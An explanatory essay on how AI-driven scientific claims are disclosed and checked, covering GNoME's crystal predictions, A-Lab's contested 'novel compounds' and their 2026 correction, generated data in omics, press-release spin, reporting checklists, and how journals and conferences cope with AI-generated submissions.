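A company that has not tested its compound can say so in a few words. Disclosure is harder to word once somebody has done an experiment, because readers tend to assume the experiment supports everything in the announcement. Two papers from 29 November 2023 illustrate this. One described millions of crystals that Google DeepMind had predicted by computer. The other reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made some predicted compounds and that they were new.

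### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

Google DeepMind's GNoME model looks for crystals that should be stable according to quantum-mechanical calculations. Google DeepMind (2023) announced 2.2 million predictions, picked out the 380,000 most stable as candidates for laboratories to make, and claimed to have "multiplied the number of technologically viable materials known to humanity". DeepMind did call them predictions, but "technologically viable" suggests that somebody has found a use for the materials, and the calculations covered only stability.

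DeepMind also counted 736 predicted structures that outside laboratories had made independently. These are good evidence that the model can find real crystals. They don't give a success rate, because they are all crystals that chemists found without GNoME, and nobody has tried to make a random sample of the 380,000 predicted structures.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists in California, checked parts of the list. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, they call the method "an exciting advance" but report finding "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. They call a compound a material only if it has shown some use, so they write, in a line quoted by The Stack, that the 384,870 compositions "cannot yet be regarded as materials". This objection is partly about the word "material", but their others concern the chemistry.

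About 11% of the entries contain radioactive elements that few laboratories could work with. Actinium, promethium and protactinium account for 18,138 of these entries. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium.

A more common problem is that GNoME assigns similar atoms to separate positions. One predicted crystal contains terbium and samarium, whose ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. The prediction gives each element its own set of positions. In a furnace the two would almost certainly mix, because heat favours mixing. The calculation omits this effect because it assumes a temperature of absolute zero. The mixed compound would have the same structure as a known lanthanum compound.

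Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and found a known compound with a matching structure for each. A match could contain different elements, so chemists had not necessarily made the ten compounds themselves. For example, the match for a compound of actinium and thallium was one of lanthanum and rubidium. Because the sample was so small, the true share of entries with such a match could plausibly be as low as 70%.

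DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all claims in the GNoME paper, and pointed to the hundreds of predicted materials that scientists had made independently. It also argued that small changes in composition can lead to important applications, according to enikos.gr, a Greek news site summarising a BBC report. That is true in general, since a trace of impurity greatly changes how silicon conducts electricity. But a stability calculation can't show the effect in a particular compound, so somebody has to measure it.

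### How A-Lab identified its products

A-Lab's robots mix powders, heat them in a furnace, grind the product and measure it with X-rays. The original paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), reports that the laboratory made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures, and the team cross-checked them against DeepMind's data.

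The method of identification, X-ray diffraction, measures the spacing between layers of atoms. Layers a distance d apart reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at angles θ for which

nλ = 2d sin θ,

where n is a whole number. A crystal has many sets of layers, so it produces a series of peaks at particular angles, which chemists use like a fingerprint. The product of a furnace is often a mixture of several compounds, and their peaks overlap.

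A neural network first guessed which compounds were in each powder. The laboratory had no measured diffraction patterns for its targets, so the team simulated them from the calculated structures. A second program then did a Rietveld refinement. It calculated the pattern that the guessed mixture should produce, and adjusted quantities such as the spacing of the atoms and the amount of each compound until this pattern came close to the measured one. The laboratory stopped working on a target once that compound made up more than half of the product.

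A refinement starts from a list of compounds and can sometimes fit the data fairly well even if the list is wrong. A-Lab's refinement program also had little training. In the supplement, Szymanski and colleagues report that they trained it on eight patterns from one compound, a lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. The 58 targets, by comparison, contained 33 elements.

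### The objections to A-Lab's claim

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected on social media within days. He told VentureBeat that some of the fitted models were "utterly, completely different" from the data. Leslie Schoop of Princeton then joined him for a full analysis, published as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined all 41 compounds and two more that the A-Lab team had made with human help, and concluded that none had been new when the A-Lab paper came out.

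Some of their objections concern how compounds were identified. In many cases, they found that known compounds explained the peaks better than the target did. They argue that anyone who claims a new compound must first try to explain the data with the known compounds that could form from the same ingredients, even if the target fits well.

The other main objection is about disorder, the same problem that Cheetham and Seshadri found in GNoME. Suppose a crystal has layers of metal atoms 4 Å apart. If metals A and B are mixed at random, all the layers are alike on average, and X-rays of a common laboratory wavelength, 1.54 Å, produce a first peak at a diffraction angle (2θ) of about 22°. If the layers alternate between A and B, the pattern repeats only every 8 Å, and an extra peak appears at about 11°. An experimenter needs to see that peak before claiming to have made the ordered compound,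 but it can be too faint to detect if A and B have similar numbers of electrons.

The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because random mixtures are hard to calculate, so the A-Lab targets were all ordered. Leeman and colleagues think that about two thirds of the reported successes were disordered versions that chemists already knew. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated refinement was at "completely novice human level".

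A few compounds were correctly identified but already known, and other groups had reported three of those after DeepMind copied the main crystal database. A claim of novelty therefore needs a date, since a compound that is new when a team chooses its targets can be known by the time the paper appears.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about the quality of the analysis, but it doesn't support the claim that the compounds were new. Even software that identifies compounds perfectly can't establish that they are new without searching the literature.

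### The correction

Nature published an *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues in 2026, more than two years after the paper. The team had refined all the X-ray patterns again by hand, and outside reviewers had checked the work. The correction removed one of the 41 compounds because the laboratory's training data had included it by mistake. The team confirmed 36 of the other 40 and found the X-ray evidence for the remaining four inconclusive. The corrected paper has a new title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

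| | Original paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Last words of the title | "novel materials" | "inorganic materials" |
| Result | 41 of 58 targets (71%) | 36 of 57 targets (63%) |
| Earlier reports | None known for 52 of the 58 targets | The same or closely related compositions for many targets |
| What the calculations can identify | "new, stable and synthesizable materials" | "synthesizable materials" |

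The team says that "novel" was open to misinterpretation and that it meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". In the original paper, the team did describe the targets as "new to the lab". But it wrote in the same sentence that, to the best of its knowledge, 52 of them had no previous synthesis reports, so readers who thought the compounds were new to science had understood the paper correctly.

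The two sides now disagree less than the headlines suggest. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so the A-Lab team can count a powder as a success while Leeman and colleagues classify it as a known compound. They still disagree about what the powders contain, since the A-Lab team says that each of the 36 patterns fits well only if the target is included.

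The old claim remains even in the paper itself. In the PubMed Central copy, the corrected abstract gives 36 compounds, but a one-sentence summary below it still gives "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets".

A-Lab had made the compounds, which is what critics of computer predictions usually ask for. The experiment could show that a powder contained a certain compound, but establishing that the compound was new required a search of the literature, and nobody had searched it carefully enough.

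### A stricter test of predicted crystals

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) at the University of Florida have since tested database predictions with a stricter definition of success. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, they tried to make 34 compounds that three databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

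| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
| The structure that at least one database predicted to be stable | 6 |
| A different structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A material in which elements share positions at random | 11 |
| A mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

Only three of the first six were clearly new compounds. Two others were already in the literature, and the sixth was a close relative of a known compound. Three successes out of 34 is about 9%, but the failures don't prove that the other predictions were wrong, because a slower method might produce some of those compounds.

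The success rate also depends heavily on which predicted compounds researchers try to make. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a well-understood chemical family, and another that tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. A press release that calls a crystal "predicted stable" would be more useful if it also gave the success rate for similar crystals.

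The Florida team at first missed the earlier reports, just as the A-Lab team had. One of its targets, a compound of yttrium, tin and copper, was in the main database of measured crystals, but the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical". The label meant only that the Materials Project had not matched the entry to an experiment. The team later searched more thoroughly, found the original papers on this and two other compounds, and said so in its own paper.

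### An eye drug and an enzyme

FutureHouse, a nonprofit, called an eye drug proposed by its AI system, Robin, a "novel treatment". A literature search could support "novel", at least for the new use, but "treatment" required evidence from patients. A title such as "An AI system proposes a glaucoma drug that increases waste uptake in cultured eye cells" would have avoided the problem.

In September 2026, Anthropic said its AI system Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen gave a different account in The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

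If the group is right, the announcement needed to say what Claude had been given, much as OpenAI needed to explain the rumours behind its Navier–Stokes proof. A label stating the evidence status wouldn't have helped, because laboratory tests that show an enzyme works can't show who found it.

### When generated data replace measurements

In the cases so far, people knew which numbers came from a model and which from an instrument. This is harder to tell when a model generates the data. *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (Burger, 2026) discusses this problem for experiments that measure thousands of genes or proteins at once. The article became widely known in August through *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026). It is an opinion piece about ten possible uses of generated data and doesn't measure how often false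 discoveries happen.

Burger separates generated hypotheses from generated evidence. If a model suggests a useless drug candidate, the laboratory wastes some time and money, but an experiment should expose the mistake. If a model fills in missing measurements or replaces a control group, later steps may not expose its errors. Burger told Öz that a model can also distort real signals during a long analysis, and that the researcher will have trouble noticing. An invented protein measurement is harder to spot than a sixth finger in a generated picture because it looks like any other number.

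Burger's rule is to use a model only where an undetected error can't produce a false discovery. Generated control data are fairly safe by this standard, because errors should make the controls more varied and a real effect harder to see.

This works only if the errors add variety. Suppose 20 treated mice have an average protein level of 11.5 and 20 untreated mice an average of 10, with a standard deviation of 3 in both groups. The difference isn't statistically significant (t is about 1.6). If the untreated mice are replaced with 20 generated ones that have the same average but a standard deviation of only 1, the same difference becomes significant (t is about 2.1), and the researcher may report an effect that the real data didn't support. Burger assumes that the generated data have no obvious bias, but that would be hard to check without real controls.

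*Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* reports tests on 12 large datasets, in which unrealistic records could be very common but mostly did not make prediction models trained on the data any worse. That is reassuring for someone who needs training data, but less so for someone looking for a difference in one particular protein, since a model can predict well on average even if a few of the relationships in its training data are false.

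A sentence in the methods section is too weak a disclosure for such data, because someone who downloads the table will probably not read that section. The table itself should mark each generated value, so that another researcher can remove those values and check whether the result still holds. If it doesn't, the abstract should disclose this.

### How often papers and press releases overstate results

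Researchers use "spin" to mean reporting that makes results look better than the evidence warrants. In 2023, Andaur Navarro and colleagues published a review of 152 studies that used machine learning to predict patients' diagnoses or outcomes. In 86 of the studies, the researchers recommended using their model in practice, but 74 of those 86 papers included no test on outside data.

This doesn't show that 74 models were bad, and some may have passed such a test later. The studies date from 2018 and 2019. But a doctor who followed the recommendation would have relied on a result with a low evidence status, perhaps without realising it.

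Press offices add their own exaggeration. In 2014, Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories.

| Exaggeration beyond the paper | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
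| Claims about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists may have copied the exaggeration from press releases, or some topics may lead both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Adams and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in 2019, with 312 health press releases from nine press offices. For some releases, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence. For others, they suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. The remaining releases received both kinds of suggestion or neither.

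The suggestions had a small effect, partly because press officers didn't always use them and some releases in the comparison group were already careful. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases with suggested wording and 52% without. When the researchers compared releases by the wording actually sent out, 60% of news headlines matched the evidence if the release did, and 32% if it didn't. This larger difference doesn't come from a randomised comparison, and careful press offices may also deal with more careful journalists.

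News stories included separate caveats much less often. Even when a press release contained an explicit statement about cause and effect, only about 20% of the stories carried one. So a company should put the evidence status in the headline and the main claim, because journalists will usually leave out a warning in the fourth paragraph. If a journalist keeps only "Model predicts that K blocks a kidney protein", readers can still see that the claim is a prediction.

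The trial found no sign that cautious wording reduces news coverage, which press officers often worry about. But both studies covered health news from before chatbots, and neither tested claims about AI predictions. Companies that want to impress investors may also be less interested in modest headlines than university press offices are.

### What the reporting checklists require

TRIPOD+AI, which Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies of models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. A paper's title should state whether the study develops or evaluates a model, and name the patients and the outcome. "Development of a model to predict kidney failure within five years in adults with diabetes" would comply, unlike "AI spots kidney failure early". From the first title, a careful reader could tell that the study developed a model and might not have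 tested it elsewhere.

Authors should also report the uncertainty in the model's performance, discuss the study's limitations, and explain what further research the model needs. A separate list covers the abstract, which is useful because many people read only the abstract.

REFORMS, by Kapoor and colleagues (2024), is a 32-item checklist for any science that uses machine learning. Authors have to name the population their claim is about, show that the training and test data are properly separate, and give evidence that the result holds more widely. They also have to say where they don't expect it to hold, which is close to Li's proposal that authors state what their evidence doesn't support. A-Lab had to drop a compound because its training and test data weren't properly separate.

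Authors have a poor record of following such checklists. Andaur Navarro and colleagues checked the same 152 studies against the original 2015 TRIPOD checklist, and the typical paper fully reported only 39% of the items. Fewer than 5% had an adequate title, and none had a complete abstract. Those papers are older than both new checklists, so authors may do better now. But editors who want compliance should probably check the title and abstract themselves, which takes a few minutes.

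Both checklists are for research papers and don't cover press releases or database entries. They also reveal more about how authors tested a model than about whether a discovery is new.

### Where to state the evidence status

A-Lab's corrected results show what fuller disclosure could look like. The wording below is invented, but the facts come from the corrected paper.

| Place | Disclosure |
|---|---|
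| Title | "Robotic synthesis of 36 computationally predicted compounds" |
| Abstract | "We counted partly disordered versions as successes. Earlier reports exist of the same or closely related compositions for many targets." |
| Main figure | Separate colours for ordered products, disordered products, inconclusive results and failures |
| Press release | "A robotic laboratory made 36 of 57 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so. Chemists had already reported many of them or their close relatives." |
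| Database entry | The calculated structure, the measured structure if there is one, the method, the date of the literature search, and a link to any correction |

The database entry needs the most detail, because other programs will copy it with nobody there to explain it. It should also distinguish "nobody has made this" from "we found no report of anyone making this". The yttrium compound was "theoretical" only in the second sense.

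These rules would have helped a lot with GNoME, where everyone agrees on what DeepMind calculated and the dispute is about what to call it. They would have helped less with A-Lab in 2023. The team believed that it had made 41 compounds and that most had never been reported, so a label written in good faith would have contained the same mistake. A chemist who knew about crystal disorder might have caught it before publication. Palgrave was able to catch it within days because the team had released its X-ray data.

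## Whether human review can keep up with the volume

Robert Palgrave found problems in A-Lab's data within days, but few chemists could have done the same, and AI systems can produce results around the clock. Almost everyone agrees that people check results more slowly than AI systems produce them, but they disagree about who should bear the resulting burden.

Developers of AI research systems tend to see review as a bottleneck, since a correct result helps nobody while it waits for a referee. Their critics say that releasing unreviewed output only moves the checking to readers, each of whom has to repeat it. The chairs of the position-paper track at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, write that submitting AI-generated text "externalises the cost of verifying that work". Even Lu and colleagues, who built the AI Scientist, list "taxing overwhelmed review systems" among its risks. *How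 AI could slow scientific progress* compares faster production of papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the slowdown.

### What it costs to write and check a paper

*AI researchers are coming* (Sachs, 2026) reports that Sakana AI put the cost at as little as $15 per paper when it introduced the AI Scientist in 2024. Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, gave Scientific American an estimate of about $140 for the later workshop paper. Social Science Space (2026) describes a February demonstration in which FARS, a system from the Singapore start-up Analemma, wrote 166 machine-learning papers. *ScientistTwo* (2026) gives an average for a newer system that runs longer experiments.

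| System | Cost per paper | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, workshop paper | About $140 | 15 hours |
| FARS | About $1,100 | 417 hours for 166 papers |
| ScientistTwo | $3,765 | 2 to 3 days |

AI papers cost more to produce with the newer systems, but they still cost far less than a semester of a graduate student's time.

Whether human review can keep up depends mostly on what the reviewer has to do. In the study by Si and colleagues, a review took 52.5 minutes on average and cost $50. At that rate, reading and reviewing each of the 166 FARS papers three times would take one person about 436 hours, or 11 working weeks, and cost $150 per paper. Repeating each study, at the 103 hours that Si's participants needed, would take more than nine working years.

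OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts are harder to read. If each takes a specialist 40 hours, reading them all would take 28,880 hours, or about 16 years of work at 1,800 hours a year. Forty hours is a guess, and the claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture could occupy several experts for much longer. Reading one manuscript from each of the 372 families would roughly halve the total.

At an assumed $100 an hour, reading all 722 would cost about $2.9 million, less than half of NPR's lowest estimate of the cost of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work alone. OpenAI could afford this, but it would have more trouble finding hundreds of specialists willing to put their own research aside for a week.

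Submissions by people are growing too. *Record-Breaking Submissions*, a forum post by root, reports that ICLR received 19,797 papers for 2026, up 70% from 11,672 the year before. By its figures, submissions had already grown 47% and then 60% in the two preceding years, so AI can't be the whole explanation. *An analysis of AI-generated content* reports that submissions to one workshop rose from 143 to 320 and then to 801 in two years.

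Editors and reviewers can also no longer reject weak papers after a glance at the prose. Clear, sophisticated writing used to be a sign of good work. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) describes research by De Vaan and colleagues which found that, in papers written with language models, such writing often goes with work that journals and conferences don't accept.

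### Ma's argument about costs

In May 2026, Ma made the general argument that writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept out many people who had nothing to report. AI has removed most of that barrier without making papers much easier to check. Ma expects "epistemic pollution", in which plausible but unreliable work enters the literature faster than anyone can filter it out.

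Ma doubts that better AI will solve the problem. Paper mills, which sell papers to researchers who need publications, can keep using bad models after good ones exist. Better AI also lets one person generate many more papers, and even a better checker still has to work through each one.

The second point is weaker than the first, because software can check many papers at once too, as AAAI's system did for under a dollar each. Having a person separate the real problems from the false alarms is still expensive.

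Ma's "blueprint", a graph of a paper's argument, would shift some of the work of checking from readers to authors. Ma concedes that a dishonest author could generate a convincing blueprint as easily as a convincing paper, and that the time savings are still a hypothesis.

Ma concentrates on whether a claim follows from its evidence, and suggests that reviewers can often form a first opinion of novelty from an abstract and their knowledge of the field. In machine-checked mathematics, novelty is harder to judge than validity. Lean checks the steps with little effort, but it takes a specialist to find out whether someone has already had the idea.

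### Restrictions at arXiv and the conferences

arXiv's computer science section announced its peer-review rule for survey articles on 31 October 2025, in *Attention Authors* (2025). The rule also covers position papers, which argue for an opinion. This protects arXiv's moderators, but somebody else still has to do the reviewing.

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the section, announced penalties for authors who leave "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. His examples, reported by 404 Media, include invented references and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. These authors are banned from arXiv for a year, and after that arXiv will take their papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

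arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described milder terms to CERN Courier (2026) in July. The peer-review condition applies "in a number of cases", he said, and typically ends after three such papers. He also called the penalties enforcement of existing policy. Moderators have to verify the evidence first, and authors can appeal, according to TechSpot.

The rule is easy to apply because a moderator can see that a reference doesn't exist without understanding the paper. It is also reasonable to distrust results from authors who didn't read their own reference list. But an author can delete the telltale signs and leave a false result in place. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts liked the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Sigurðsson says that suspect papers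 already put "a major strain" on staff and volunteers, and that detection tools soon go out of date.

NeurIPS went further in its 2026 position-paper track. It required people to write the papers and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The chairs ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 969 submissions. They rejected 178 without review and asked for evidence that another 123 had complied with the rule, such as a version from before AI was used.

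The detector's results depended heavily on the length of the passages it checked. With passages of 250 to 350 words, it marked every passage as AI-written in 28.2% of the papers, but with passages of about 100 words, it did so in only 2.2%. The chairs based their decisions on the shorter passages and on other signs, such as authors' denials that they had used AI. Detecting AI writing doesn't show whether an argument is sound. The chairs' better reason for the rule is that a reader of AI-written text can't tell whether the author checked it.

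In a March retrospective on its 2026 review process, ICLR (2026) reported that many submissions cited documents that didn't exist. For 2027, the conference is relying on disclosure, and its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on AI use.

Reviewers use AI too. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML, another large machine-learning conference, rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on using language models. Conferences that rely on authors to review each other's work can't assume that those authors will write the reviews themselves.

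### Thorp's editorial and a reply from Fudan

On 16 July 2026 H. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of *Science*, published the editorial "AI in scientific publishing: Slower, worse, and more expensive". Zhao Bin of Fudan University in Shanghai answered it in ten points, which the Chinese business site Huxiu published as *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (2026). According to Zhao, Thorp credits AI with real advances in protein structures and materials, but argues that its errors and invented references give journals more to check, and that these errors will persist as long as researchers use language models.

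Thorp explains in *Hating and loving AI in 2026* that *Science* uses software to find altered images and missing data, and that this improves its papers. But the journal has to license the software, and people have to interpret its reports and deal with whatever it finds. Thorp says he knows what it costs because he has to request the money.

Zhao accepts that journals have more checking to do but calls this growing pains. He blames universities that demand publications, and says the extra work at journals should be weighed against the labour AI saves in laboratories. He also complains that the editorial contains no figures on rejections, false alarms or editors' time.

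Zhao's complaint about figures is fair, although he has the same problem. He claims without a source that AI has made producing junk papers more than a hundred times as efficient, and if that were true it would mostly help Thorp's case. He is right that higher costs at journals don't show that science as a whole is worse off. But the time saved and the extra work go to different people: a laboratory saves a month by using AI, and a volunteer it doesn't pay spends a weekend finding its mistakes.

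They disagree less about what to do. Zhao wants AI to screen papers and check references while people judge originality and ethics. *Science* already does some of this. In *First Editorial of 2026*, Phelan summarises an editorial in which Thorp said that AI would let scientists do more if they chose the right uses.

### More review where errors cost more

One compromise is to match the review to the harm an error could do. A scale might look like this:

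| Output | Check before release |
|---|---|
| Predictions in a research database | A named person approves the collection, its labels and the results of a test on a sample |
| A manuscript with a new scientific claim | A specialist reads it, and someone reruns the main analysis |
| A claim that patients may act on | The same, and a clinician approves the headline and summary |

This puts the scarce experts where they can prevent the most harm. However, somebody has to assign the level of review before anyone has examined the work, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to choose the lowest. The level should also rise when the use changes, as when a company moves compound K from a table to a headline.

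### What a random sample can show

A publisher could also have experts check a random sample before a bulk release. Suppose they examine 60 items and find no errors. If a share p of the whole collection is wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct items is

(1 − p)⁶⁰.

If experts check about 60 randomly chosen predictions and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. A collection of a million predictions could still contain up to about 50,000 errors. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the experts would need to check about 3,000 predictions without finding an error.

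Reviewing a sample of 60 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take 2,400 hours at the assumed 40 hours each. That is 16 months of work for one person, compared with 16 years to review them all. Even if all 60 were correct, as many as 33 of the 722 could still be wrong.

The calculation assumes that the experts recognise every error they see. If they notice only half, finding no errors in a sample of 60 is compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. Reviewers often miss mistakes, so a publisher should test the experts with planted errors and adjust the limit for the share they catch.

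Audits are poor at finding rare, grave errors. Suppose one prediction in 10,000 would lead a chemist to make something dangerous. A million predictions would contain about 100 such errors, but a sample of 60 would have a 0.6% chance of including at least one. The error rate also gives a misplaced atom in an obscure protein the same weight as a wrong dose. A publisher who can guess where the dangerous items are should search for them separately, for instance by having a toxicologist examine every prediction that involves a known poison.

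The sample also has to be random, and someone other than the publisher should draw it after the collection is final. Otherwise the publisher could correct the 60 sampled items and release the rest unchanged.

### Charging the people who submit in bulk

Conferences have begun to require people who submit many papers to do extra work or pay a fee. ICML's 2026 rules target "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. Authors must cite and discuss their own related submissions, and the conference may reject all of an author's papers for abuse by a co-author, even if the author knew nothing about it. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) urges group leaders to be vigilant. Anyone with four or more submissions has to review or help to organise the conference.

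In 2026, about 20% of ICLR submissions had no author who was also an ICLR reviewer. For 2027, ICLR allows each author only one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors. The rule limits submissions from people who add to the reviewing load but cannot share it. It also limits newcomers with two good papers, and may tempt some of them to add a qualified colleague who did none of the work.

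The artificial intelligence conference IJCAI-ECAI charges $100 per submission and uses the money to support reviewers. Its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) waives the fee for a paper if none of its authors appears on another submission. The fee would hardly deter anyone who spends $1,100 or $3,765 to produce each paper, but it would cover two reviews at the rate Si and colleagues paid.

These rules don't bind a company that publishes on its own website or GitHub, as OpenAI did. Universities and funders could still decline to count such results until the company pays for an independent audit. The auditors should answer to a journal or learned society, because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick lenient ones.

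### The cost of waiting

Review before release is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs, including the cost of delaying correct results. In symbols, the condition is

pcH > R + (1 − p)D,

where p is the chance that a claim is wrong, c the chance that the reviewer catches the error, H the harm the wrong claim would do, R the cost of the review, and D the loss from delaying a correct claim. All the numbers below are assumptions.

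Suppose 10% of the entries in a research database are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors. A laboratory uses one entry in 100, and each wrong entry it uses wastes $10,000. The average harm from a wrong entry is then $100, so reviewing an entry prevents 0.1 × 0.5 × $100, or $5, of harm. A review that takes an hour and costs $100 isn't worth doing, even if the delay does no harm.

The same hour of review is worthwhile just before an experiment. The laboratory then knows it will use the entry, so the review prevents an average of $500 of waste. So for a database like AlphaFold's, the best person to check a structure is usually the biologist who is about to rely on it.

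Suppose a company wants to announce that its model has found a new use for a common drug. There is a 50% chance that the announcement is wrong, and a reviewer would again catch half of such errors. If it is wrong, 200 patients will change their treatment and lose an average of $5,000 each in side effects or lost benefit. The review therefore prevents $250,000 of harm on average. A week of an expert's time costs $4,000. If the claim is right and the 200 patients each lose $100 of benefit by waiting a week, the expected cost of the delay is $10,000. The review would be worthwhile even if the harm were only a tenth as large.

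But health claims shouldn't always wait for review. If a model finds signs that a widely used drug damages the heart, patients will keep taking it during the review. The company should tell the drug regulator at once and say plainly how little it has checked.
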